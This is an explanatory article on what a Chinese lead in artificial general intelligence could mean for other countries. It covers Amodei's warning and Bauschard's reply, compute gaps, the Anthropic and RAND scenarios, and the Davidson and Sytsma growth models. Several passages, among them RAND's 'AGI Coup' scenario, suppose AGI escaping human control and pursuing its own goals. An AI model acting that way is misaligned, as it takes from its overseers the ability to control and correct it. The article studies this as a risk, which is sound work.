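# Risks to other countries if China leads in artificial general intelligence

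## What it would mean for China to lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that humans can do, at least as well as they can. Nobody has yet built a system that clearly meets that standard. Most of the laboratories close to it are in the United States and China. People in governments, AI companies and research institutes disagree about what would happen to other countries if China built AGI first and its government controlled it. Those countries might lose income, military security, political freedom at home or a say in international rules. Some of those losses would follow from any single government controlling AGI, while others would depend on China's party-state, in which the Communist Party directs the state, the army and, where it chooses, private firms.

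Definitions of AGI vary. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Superpowers and AGI* (Jacob Stokes, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, defines it more loosely as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A system could meet the looser definition and still be poor at whole kinds of work that matter to a state, so two people who disagree about whether AGI would upend world politics may have different definitions in mind. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many people in the industry expect a quick step from AGI to superintelligence, which they call an intelligence explosion, because AI systems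 that can do research can improve AI systems.

A country leads when its AI is clearly more capable than any other country's for some length of time. The lead may not last. Much of the alarm is about something larger, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one big enough to allow complete world domination. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) describes superpowers racing for AI that would give them roughly this kind of advantage, and in one of its outcomes a single superpower ends up beyond challenge. But a country could lead without gaining such an advantage. It could stay ahead for a year, make money from its lead, and then fall behind. Even Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models and wants the United States to stay well ahead, says in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.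 The paper describes an ongoing contest for advantage instead.

A lead of a given length is a larger advantage when AI is improving faster. Suppose capability on some measure doubles every *d* months. A country *m* months behind then has 2^(−m/d) of the leader's capability. With a gap of nine months and a doubling time of a year, the follower has about 60 percent of the leader's capability. If the doubling time is three months, it has 12.5 percent. Real capabilities can't be measured this neatly, but the relationship holds, so a gap that looked harmless could worry people once progress speeds up.

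### Amodei's claim and Bauschard's reply

The best-known recent statement of the fear of a Chinese lead comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should slow down so that safety work can keep up, but that companies in democracies can slow only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. Amodei agrees with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticizes in *The Race to What?*. Bessent had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI in June, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website.

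Amodei argues that other countries are at risk whether or not the Chinese projects can make their AI do what they intend. If they fail, everyone is exposed to AI that nobody controls. If they succeed, the Chinese government can dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei considers the risk urgent, saying that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI.

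Anthropic describes some of the ways a better model could make a state stronger. A government that controls a model with a new skill in targeting, or in finding software flaws, could deploy it within weeks. Better models also speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI could widen into a lead in other military technologies. Anthropic gives its own Claude Mythos Preview as an example. If a Chinese laboratory had built that model first, Beijing would have had first use of a system that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together without human help. At home, a ruler would need fewer human enforcers to watch and punish people. Anthropic competes with Chinese firms, and the policies it recommends would hold those firms back. This is a reason to check each of its claims separately, though it does not refute them.

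Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, argues that Amodei goes straight from "China might lead" to "China could dominate" without specifying what China would lead in, by how much, or for how long. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that it needs defences against Chinese drones and cyber weapons. But different countries could lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing, energy, and the use of AI in schools and hospitals. Bauschard's example of a specific capability gap that would matter is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could not detect the attack, counter it or recover from it. Similarly, a lead in benchmark scores would not provide the minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines that drones require.

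In mid-2026, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, topped a global ranking for agentic coding, which is software work that an AI does on its own. China led in that narrow sense, but the balance of power did not change afterward.

Bauschard's other main criticism is that Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, then treats it as an obedient tool of the state whenever China comes up. This seems only half fair, because the first half of Amodei's dilemma is that Chinese projects might lose control. The criticism does apply to the second half, where Amodei assumes that control holds and that international politics otherwise stays much as it is.

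### Five conditions

For a Chinese lead to do the damage Amodei describes, five things have to be true.

1. **A Chinese developer gets ahead.** It builds AGI first, or at least holds clearly more capable AI than anyone else.
2. **The government controls the system.** Beijing has to be able to direct the developer, and the developer has to be able to direct the AI.
3. **The lead converts into power.** Someone has to turn the model into goods, weapons, intelligence or influence.
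4. **The lead lasts.** Other countries must fail to catch up quickly through diffusion, the spread of a technology by trade, copying, hiring, spying or theft.
5. **The government uses the power against others.** It might do so by force, or by threats that it never has to carry out.

Because all five have to hold, moderate doubt about each one adds up. As a hypothetical illustration, if each had a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. If each had a one-in-two chance, it would be about 3 percent.

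Some dangers don't require every condition on the list, though. An AGI that escapes its makers could harm other countries even if Beijing controlled nothing, so this danger grows where government control fails. Other countries could also come to rely on Chinese AI without China leading, if the models are cheap and good enough.

Stokes is most useful on conversion. Building AGI, Stokes argues, would not give either country dominance automatically. A state would have to apply it to particular valuable tasks, and the AGI would have to do those tasks more cheaply or better than the alternatives. Sometimes the conversion might not work. Stokes names five mechanisms through which AGI could raise or lower a country's power:

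- boosted economic growth and productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Loss of control belongs on the list because Stokes is tracking how states might lose power as well as gain it.

Stokes also divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. The phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, leaving no clear day on which China "had" AGI and others could react. Stokes recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a Chinese lead could be temporary.

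How long a lead would last is equally uncertain. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether leading in AI brings a geopolitical advantage, since a fast follower might get most of the benefits. But a follower without enough compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, might never catch up. They are writing about an American lead. If China led, the main follower would be the United States, which has far more compute, so China's lead might well be short. Countries with little compute of their own could not count on catching up. RAND has a separate study of when early AGI leads become durable economic dominance and when they bring only temporary gains.

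### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

China is behind, but published estimates of the gap range from a few months to nine. In April 2026, the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* put the US lead at three to six months. Anthropic said in May that US systems were at least several months ahead, but called such estimates necessarily uncertain. In the newest estimate, from late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

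Test scores, however, show China catching up with the US. ChinaTechNews (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the performance gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent by October.

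The two kinds of figure may both be right. Scores bunch together when the best models approach the top of a test, so a small difference in percentage points can represent many months of work. Public rankings also leave out models that a company holds back, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The November figure also includes the expected effect of new American restrictions. Months are probably the better guide to who might reach AGI first, though none of these numbers measures distance to AGI.

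The gap in compute is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans, which projects that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study which estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. Bauschard, who argues against Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, but warns that sources count data centres differently. China is short of compute because its firms have no access to the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need.

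Chinese models stay close to US ones partly through skill, and Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent. It also points to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Anthropic, laboratories in China open thousands of fraudulent accounts with US companies and train on the answers those companies' models give. Anthropic is accusing its competitors here, but it can also cite a former researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, who called distillation a shortcut that spares a laboratory from building its own supply of training data.

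Distillation explains a close second place better than it would explain a lead, because a student model learns from what a stronger model already does and has less to copy once it catches up. Chinese laboratories also use American models as research tools, which could help them beyond that point. Both uses of American models became harder in November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new US rules on overseas data centres and tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic are delaying Chinese releases such as GLM-5.5. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

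China would therefore lead only if something changed. American companies might slow down by more than their lead, as Amodei worries, or Washington might loosen its controls. A technical breakthrough might also make AGI much cheaper to build. Pavel and colleagues discuss such a breakthrough, but they expect it to spread AGI among many developers, and China would not obviously gain the most.

China's advantages lie mostly outside the models. Anthropic lists talent, plenty of data and abundant cheap energy among them. Bauschard suggests China might have AI working in more factories, vehicles, schools and government offices even while an American model solves harder mathematics problems. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the survey found China strong in AI for the physical world, such as robots and automated factories. These strengths do little to help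 a country reach AGI first, but they could help it a good deal in using AGI once it exists.

### What Beijing is aiming at

It is unclear whether China's leaders are trying to be the first to build AGI. Stokes considers four readings of Chinese policy and concludes that it is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but China's AI community is not oriented around it the way Silicon Valley's is, and Stokes thinks it might never be.

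Anthropic sees China as a more determined rival. It says the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. But the policies Anthropic names are mostly about using AI. The "AI+" initiative promotes AI across the economy and government, and the official interest in "embodied intelligence" concerns AI in robots and other machines. On this evidence, Beijing wants broad AI leadership, and widespread use looks like a firmer goal than AGI. Chinese companies may still pursue AGI for their own reasons.

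This is only partly reassuring for other countries. A government that prioritizes wide use of AI is less likely to reach AGI first. But if AGI did arrive, a state that had spent years fitting AI into its factories, ministries and army would find it easier to put AGI to use. Anthropic similarly argues that faster adoption at home and cheap exports could outweigh the disadvantage of somewhat weaker models.

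### Two published pictures of the outcome

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one Anthropic hopes for, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the unfavourable one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China adopts AI faster than its rivals, which shifts the balance of power in its favour. Chinese military hackers have also gained further access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer markets, using older chips and second-tier models that are cheap and good enough. This gives Beijing influence over the economies that depend on these data centres.

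So the bad case is near parity between China and America. In its introduction to the paper, Anthropic mentions Chinese firms "even overtaking America", but in the scenario they never do. The scenario is therefore a poor guide to what a clear Chinese lead would look like. It is better evidence that Anthropic thinks much of the harm could come without one.

Pavel and colleagues at RAND include a Chinese lead in their eight scenarios for AGI. The scenarios differ in whether one actor or many develop AGI, and in whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. The researchers chose the scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, and tested them in 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts.

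In the "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario, China leads in selling AGI and integrating it into society. It spreads its influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. Meanwhile, the United States struggles with disinformation, unemployment and unrest. It turns to protectionism, which slows its growth and strains relations with allies whose economies are closely linked to China's.

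The scenario depends on the strong assumption that AGI favours authoritarian government. One reason given is that autocrats get bad advice because subordinates tell them what they want to hear, whereas an AGI adviser would be loyal and presumably truthful, which is a lot to assume. In another of the eight scenarios, "The AGI Coup", AGI systems pursue their own goals and escape human control, and an authoritarian state has no obvious protection against that. In a third, "Cold War 2", the two powers have roughly equal AGI and compete to tie other countries to their own systems, which is closer to Anthropic's bad case.

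Neither Anthropic's bad case nor "Authoritarian Advantage" includes the military domination that Amodei fears. In both, China gains mainly through markets, infrastructure and influence, though Anthropic's version adds hacking. This does not show that military domination is impossible, since neither was meant to cover every future, but the argument for it has to come from other sources.

### Three groups of countries

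What a country stands to lose depends a good deal on its existing power and alliances. The United States is China's nuclear-armed rival and has its own leading AI laboratories. US allies such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands rely on it for much of their defence. Many other countries are allied with neither power.

| | Income | Security | Political freedom at home | Say in world rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
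| **United States** | Export markets and the profits of its AI firms | Its military edge, and the safety of its networks from hacking | Mostly indirect harm, through foreign influence campaigns | Its leading part in setting technical and trade rules |
| **US allies** | Industries that compete with Chinese firms or sell to China | Confidence that the United States would defend them | Room to criticise Beijing without economic punishment | Influence they now have through Washington and through their chip firms |
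| **States allied to neither** | Local industry, and bargaining power over the price of AI | Control of networks that run on foreign equipment | Protection from their own rulers, who could buy better surveillance | What little they have, if two AI powers write the rules |

Nuclear weapons explain much of the difference in the security column. The United States can threaten retaliation against an attack on its own territory even if its AI is worse. Its allies depend on extended deterrence, a nuclear power's promise to defend another country, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This works only to the extent that others believe the United States would keep its promise. Allies do have one source of leverage that most other countries lack, because firms in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands make parts and machines needed to build the best AI chips.

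The third group is the most varied and has some large exceptions, such as India, which has its own nuclear weapons. Many of these countries might gain from cheap Chinese AI before they lost anything by it, and for some the gain might be worth the dependence. They also have the least reason to think an American lead would be safe for them. Pavel and colleagues briefly mention that AGI could strengthen both the United States and its adversaries relative to the rest of the world. They don't give this outcome its own scenario, because such gains tend to favour one side. For a country allied to neither, which side leads may matter less than how far ahead of it both are.

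## How an early lead could become lasting economic dominance

Technological leads have usually shrunk over time, because followers copy, hire and invest until they catch up. A lead in AGI might grow instead. The leading country could use AGI and robots to produce more output, spend that output on more AGI and robots, and pull further ahead each year without taking anything from other countries.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether economic growth alone, without war, could give the leading AI country a decisive strategic advantage. The essay, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, is openly speculative. Davidson concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

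### Why the larger economy might pull away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size never changes. If the US economy is eight times the size of Britain's today, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

Growth stays steady partly because a country cannot turn its income into more workers at will. With AGI and good enough robots, it could. More output would buy more labour, more labour would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise as the economy grew. Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

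Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant that sets how strongly the economy's size affects its growth. At any moment, the economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. In this example, k = 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
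|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

Little changes in the first 20 years. By year 40 the larger economy is growing at 10 percent a year and the smaller at 1.7 percent, and most of the divergence comes in the last decade. No real economy could follow the equation to year 50, when the larger economy becomes infinite, but the equation only has to hold long enough for one country to reach nearly all of world output. That country's economy would eventually have to double every couple of years, and Davidson thinks the best possible technology might allow doubling in weeks.

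Both countries in the example have the same technology throughout, and the larger one comes out ahead only because it is larger. In this argument, being first to AGI therefore matters mainly as a way to become the larger economy.

The premise that AGI would speed up growth is disputed, and Davidson notes that most economists do not expect it to do so by much. *AI’s Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. That estimate was for AI far weaker than AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, covers both sides. Researchers who tracked the Danish labour market found minimal effects from AI through early 2024, which fits the view that firms must reorganise for years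 before they benefit from a new technology. People who expect rapid change reply that AGI could do much of the reorganising itself.

The loop also needs machines that can do physical work, and these lag behind software. Robots have a 12 percent success rate on real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global's (2026) report on Stanford University's AI Index. An AGI that could do all office work but little manual work would speed up research long before it produced the growth in the table.

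### What could stop a country from outgrowing the rest

Because countries trade, growth may speed up with the size of a whole trading bloc rather than a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it didn't trade with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this and concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. The leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (The rise has to apply to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

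A second difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require steps that only a few firms in different countries can carry out. Davidson argues that even if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If economies were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that kept it ahead. But Davidson assumes that every country would lose the same share of its output. A leader that relied on foreign chip-making machines could lose much more than the countries that make them.

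Davidson worries most about diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to other countries. The leader has to discover each technology, while others can copy it, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. Copiers often need very little information. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, together with one graph, made similar systems much easier to build. Foreign buyers can also take apart any robot or chip that a company sells them. To prevent this, a government would have to block many profitable sales by its own companies, accepting a smaller economy now in exchange for a larger share of the world economy later.

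Davidson expects considerable diffusion unless a government makes that effort. Suppose American companies lead in AGI. They have abundant intellectual labour, but most of the world's factories, manual workers and raw materials are elsewhere. The companies would profit by selling their AI's help to, for example, German manufacturers, whose existing plants would then build the new robots. Those robots, and the next generation they helped to build, would be in Germany. Davidson sees two main ways a leader might still hold its technology back. A small group that had seized power might insist on it, or a bloc might do it for ideological or security reasons. The most likely such bloc is the United States and its allies, extending their present controls on AI chips, but Davidson says a China-led bloc could do the same.

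The last objection is that a bloc that outgrows the rest could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. Davidson finds two answers persuasive. A common ideology could hold a bloc together, and the government of a single country could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

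Davidson also argues that a country could make a temporary lead last by taking resources no one has claimed, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that took control of the rest would have far more energy than all other countries combined. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the solar system, since the others would see the danger and would have spacecraft of their own. But even a division in proportion to output could make a lead permanent. Without such a division, a leader with 90 percent of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. They could not catch up if the leader had already claimed 90 percent of the solar system's energy.

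### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

The RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) includes diffusion in its model from the start, whereas Davidson leaves it out of the equation and discusses it afterwards as an objection. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Diffusion narrows the gap between them, while several feedbacks widen it. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when the feedbacks outweigh diffusion, so that its lead grows by itself until the follower cannot catch up.

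Sytsma tracks three main gaps, each measured as the logarithm of a ratio:

- Δx, the gap in technology quality, meaning how productive AI and other methods are
- Δz, the gap in deployment, meaning how much of the economy's work AI actually does
- Δh, the gap in hardware, meaning chips, data centres and the power to run them

Gaps in technology and deployment produce a gap in income per person, Δy, which differences in ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery can enlarge. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change at these rates:

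- change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δz
- change in Δz = λz × Δz + ρ × Δx
- change in Δh = λh × Δh + μ × Δy

Each λ (lambda) is the rate at which a gap changes on its own. A negative value means that the gap closes, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. The other letters represent feedbacks: using AI widely generates data and experience that improve it (β), better AI gets used more widely (ρ), and a richer country buys more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware allows, hardware limits deployment, and Δh replaces Δz in the first line.

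The lead can start to feed on itself in three ways. The best known is an intelligence explosion, in which λx is above zero and the technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma calls another the development flywheel. Here every gap would close if left alone, but use improves the technology and better technology brings more use. With plentiful hardware, the gaps widen when that loop is stronger than the two forces that close them:

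β × ρ > λx × λz

The remaining route is a hardware moat. Chips, data centres or electricity are scarce, and the leader spends its extra income on more of them. The new hardware allows more use, which improves the technology and raises income again. If ordinary capital adjusts quickly, the gaps widen when this loop outweighs the closing of the technology gap multiplied by the closing of the hardware gap, after allowing for the leader's reinvestment:

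β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Sytsma gives several illustrative sets of values. Two of them, named "development flywheel" and "stable gap", show how the conditions work.

| | Development flywheel | Stable gap |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.2 each | −0.15 each |
| β (use improves technology) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ρ (better technology brings use) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| μ (income buys hardware) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Plentiful hardware: β × ρ against λx × λz | 0.81 > 0.04, so the gaps widen | 0.08 > 0.0225, so the gaps widen |
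| Scarce hardware: β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) | 0.09 > 0.02, so the gaps widen | 0.01 < 0.015, so the gaps close |

Under the flywheel set, the gap between leader and follower keeps growing whether hardware is scarce or plentiful. Under the stable set, the gap closes only if hardware is scarce, and then very slowly. Sytsma's equations imply that the most persistent part of the gap takes about 32 years to halve, so a follower could spend a generation behind even if the leader had no decisive advantage. If hardware became plentiful, the gap under the stable set would grow too, with its logarithm eventually doubling about every five years, so that a twofold lead would become fourfold and then sixteenfold. A chip shortage, which followers usually think of as their own problem, can therefore also hold a leader back.

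### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with ordinary capital adjusting either quickly or slowly. Sytsma used a hundredfold income gap as the marker of extreme dominance. To open that gap from an equal start over 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

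Between 20 and 24 percent of the runs were on course to converge, and between 39 and 62 percent reached the hundredfold gap, depending on the head start and how fast capital adjusted. In the rest, the lead was self-reinforcing but grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common within the 20 years but hardly changed the share of runs on course to converge, because the feedbacks determined whether the gap would grow.

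Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. Only 82 runs reached it without one, nearly all through the hardware moat. Sytsma's shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an explosion took as little as three years.

These percentages are shares of the parameter values Sytsma chose to sample, not probabilities of the outcomes. The choice matters a great deal for λx, which Sytsma drew evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion by assumption. Nearly four in five of those roughly 2,500 runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should therefore take the model as evidence that extreme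 dominance is also unlikely, while someone who expects one should be much more worried than the headline range suggests.

The top of the range for λx is also a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader after diffusion. If only an eighth stayed with the leader, the top value would fall by half.

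Sytsma also tested two ways a follower could respond once the leader was five times as rich, each at three strengths. In "full-stack denial" the follower restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. In "ecosystem containment" it limits where the leader can sell and use its AI. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

| Response at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion (weak / medium / strong) | Without one (weak / medium / strong) |
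|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3% / 6% / 12% | 30% / 68% / 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.3% / 0.6% / 0.8% | 10% / 15% / 19% |

With an intelligence explosion, even strong denial failed in almost nine cases out of ten, because the leader's research had become self-reinforcing and no longer depended much on what the follower could cut off. When the follower acted much earlier, strong denial succeeded in about a quarter of cases. Without an explosion, denial usually worked even at a fivefold gap, though those results come from only about 80 runs. Whether any country could carry out such a policy against China, and at what risk of war, is a separate question.

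Sytsma's model is better at showing which feedbacks matter than at predicting how large a gap would get, because it makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and stays under its operators' control. If people remained partly irreplaceable, that would slow the divergence but might not prevent it. The model also includes no explicit trade in goods or services between the two blocs, and no third countries that could ally with the follower. Finally, the feedbacks stay equally strong however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as there was more to copy, the gap would grow very large but remain finite, instead of widening forever.

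### Whether an AGI lead would last

Much of the disagreement about AGI leads is over whether a technology gap closes or widens when left alone, and how fast (λx in Sytsma's notation).

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons to expect the gap between a leader and its followers to close. Followers could steal a leading model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. People generally place AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand a well-resourced state's most determined attacks. Followers can also use ordinary paid access to distil a model (train their own on its outputs), or sabotage the leader's data centres. And if each further improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, advancing the frontier takes more of both than catching up with it. But the paper acknowledges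 that a thief would still need the skill to run and improve a stolen model, and that AI might help the leader defend itself.

Followers have stayed close so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the belief that AI leads last, reports that the cost of running models fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

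This record shows fast imitation, but the followers have not caught up. On Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. The lead has neither widened dramatically nor disappeared over this period, and it's hard to say from that alone what would happen if research sped up greatly.

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks what a country would do with a lead in AGI. Gwern imagines that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China. China then knows that AGI is possible, is learning how to build it, and has a strong reason to hurry. The United States could attack Chinese AI projects, try to get rival AGIs banned, share its own AGI, or simply enjoy a year of economic growth at 10 percent or more. Gwern doubts that any government has chosen among these options or would carry out the drastic ones.

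If China's economy grew at 10 percent for one year while everyone else's grew at 3 percent, and the others then caught up in technology, China's economy would be about 7 percent larger relative to theirs, which is far short of dominance. To become dominant, China would have to prevent the others from catching up or grow so fast that a single year was enough.

The main reply is that a one-year lead could be enough. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) starts from the idea that the arrival of advanced AI may resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo argues that a great power 30 years ahead of the rest during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. At the higher speed, a lead of between about four months and three years would give the same advantage. Leaks and spying would not speed up as much, because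 they depend on people and institutions that still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. By the time rivals had reverse-engineered the leader's product, the leader would be making one several generations newer.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a simple model in which the follower makes progress through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If that share is 10 percent and the leader's own research gains one unit a month more than the follower's, the gap settles at ten units, because the follower then learns one unit a month from the leader, which offsets its slower research. If AI makes the leader's monthly advantage ten times as large and the share stays at 10 percent, the gap grows toward 100 units. To keep the gap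 at ten units, the follower would have to learn from the leader ten times as fast.

A follower's human engineers could not copy the leader's products. But a follower with good AI of its own could use it to study them, and designing something from clues is usually easier than inventing it. Its success would depend on how much weaker its AI is than the leader's. An AI six months behind might be nearly as good at copying if progress is moderate, but close to useless if an intelligence explosion has happened in those six months.

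Kokotajlo's argument also fits a research project better than an economy. A laboratory can keep its discoveries secret for years if investors or a government fund it, but a country that wants to grow rich from them has to use them in factories and products, where many more people can see them. Kokotajlo recalls that Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans and expertise. Kokotajlo explains that whole economies leak far more information than AI projects do. An intelligence explosion could therefore plausibly produce a large lead in research, but to turn that lead into lasting economic dominance, the leader would still have to sell its products while protecting the methods behind them, or grow so fast that copying no longer mattered.

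### What would differ if China led

Much of this literature takes an American lead as its main example, but a Chinese leader would have different strengths. In Davidson's German example, technology spreads because the leader needs other countries' factories. China would need them much less, since it already manufactures more than any other country. CFR reports that China generates twice as much electricity as the United States and has large pools of skilled workers and strong state support for AI. If AGI made intellectual work cheap everywhere, factories and electricity would become the scarce resources, and China has the most of both. Davidson thinks a Chinese lead might raise China's share of world output above half, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

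China is far from economic dominance, producing roughly a sixth of world output at market exchange rates. If the ratio of its output to everyone else's rose eightfold, as Davidson imagines for the United States, its share would reach about 62 percent. A fourfold rise would leave it at about 44 percent, and other countries could still outgrow it by trading among themselves. China also could not easily add the output of rich allies to its own, as the United States could if it led.

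*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the US and Chinese economies, gives some support to the idea that AGI would favor China. In the simulation, the United States keeps a steady lead in output while AI only assists workers. Once AI systems produce things independently, growth depends more on their number and capability, and China starts to catch up. China's simulated AI population keeps growing rapidly, but real AI systems need chips, which China lacks.

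The same shortage of advanced chips complicates Sytsma's suggestion that China could gain an economic advantage without the best models. In the shorter *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma cites China's record of building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale. That advantage would come through the hardware moat or the development flywheel, which together produced a hundredfold gap in 82 of 4,000 runs. These routes look more likely to give China a moderate, lasting lead than an overwhelming one. The hardware moat also requires China to turn extra income into extra computing power. China can add electricity and buildings, but for now it can't add advanced chips as easily. An AGI might help China overcome the chip shortage, but the first AGI would have to run on chips China already had.

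China's political system could make it easier to withhold technology from other countries. The party-state can order companies to refuse profitable foreign sales, which Davidson considers hard for an American government to do. Davidson makes a similar point about a single AI company, which could decline any deal that helped its rivals, but thinks a company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world. To get from $1 trillion of factories and machines to more than the $400 trillion that everyone else has, it would have to double them every month for nine months. Chinese AI companies also compete hard with one another, and many of them currently publish their models' weights. To withhold the technology, Beijing would have to end that practice before anyone else had copied the model that gave China its lead.

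### What it would mean to be outgrown

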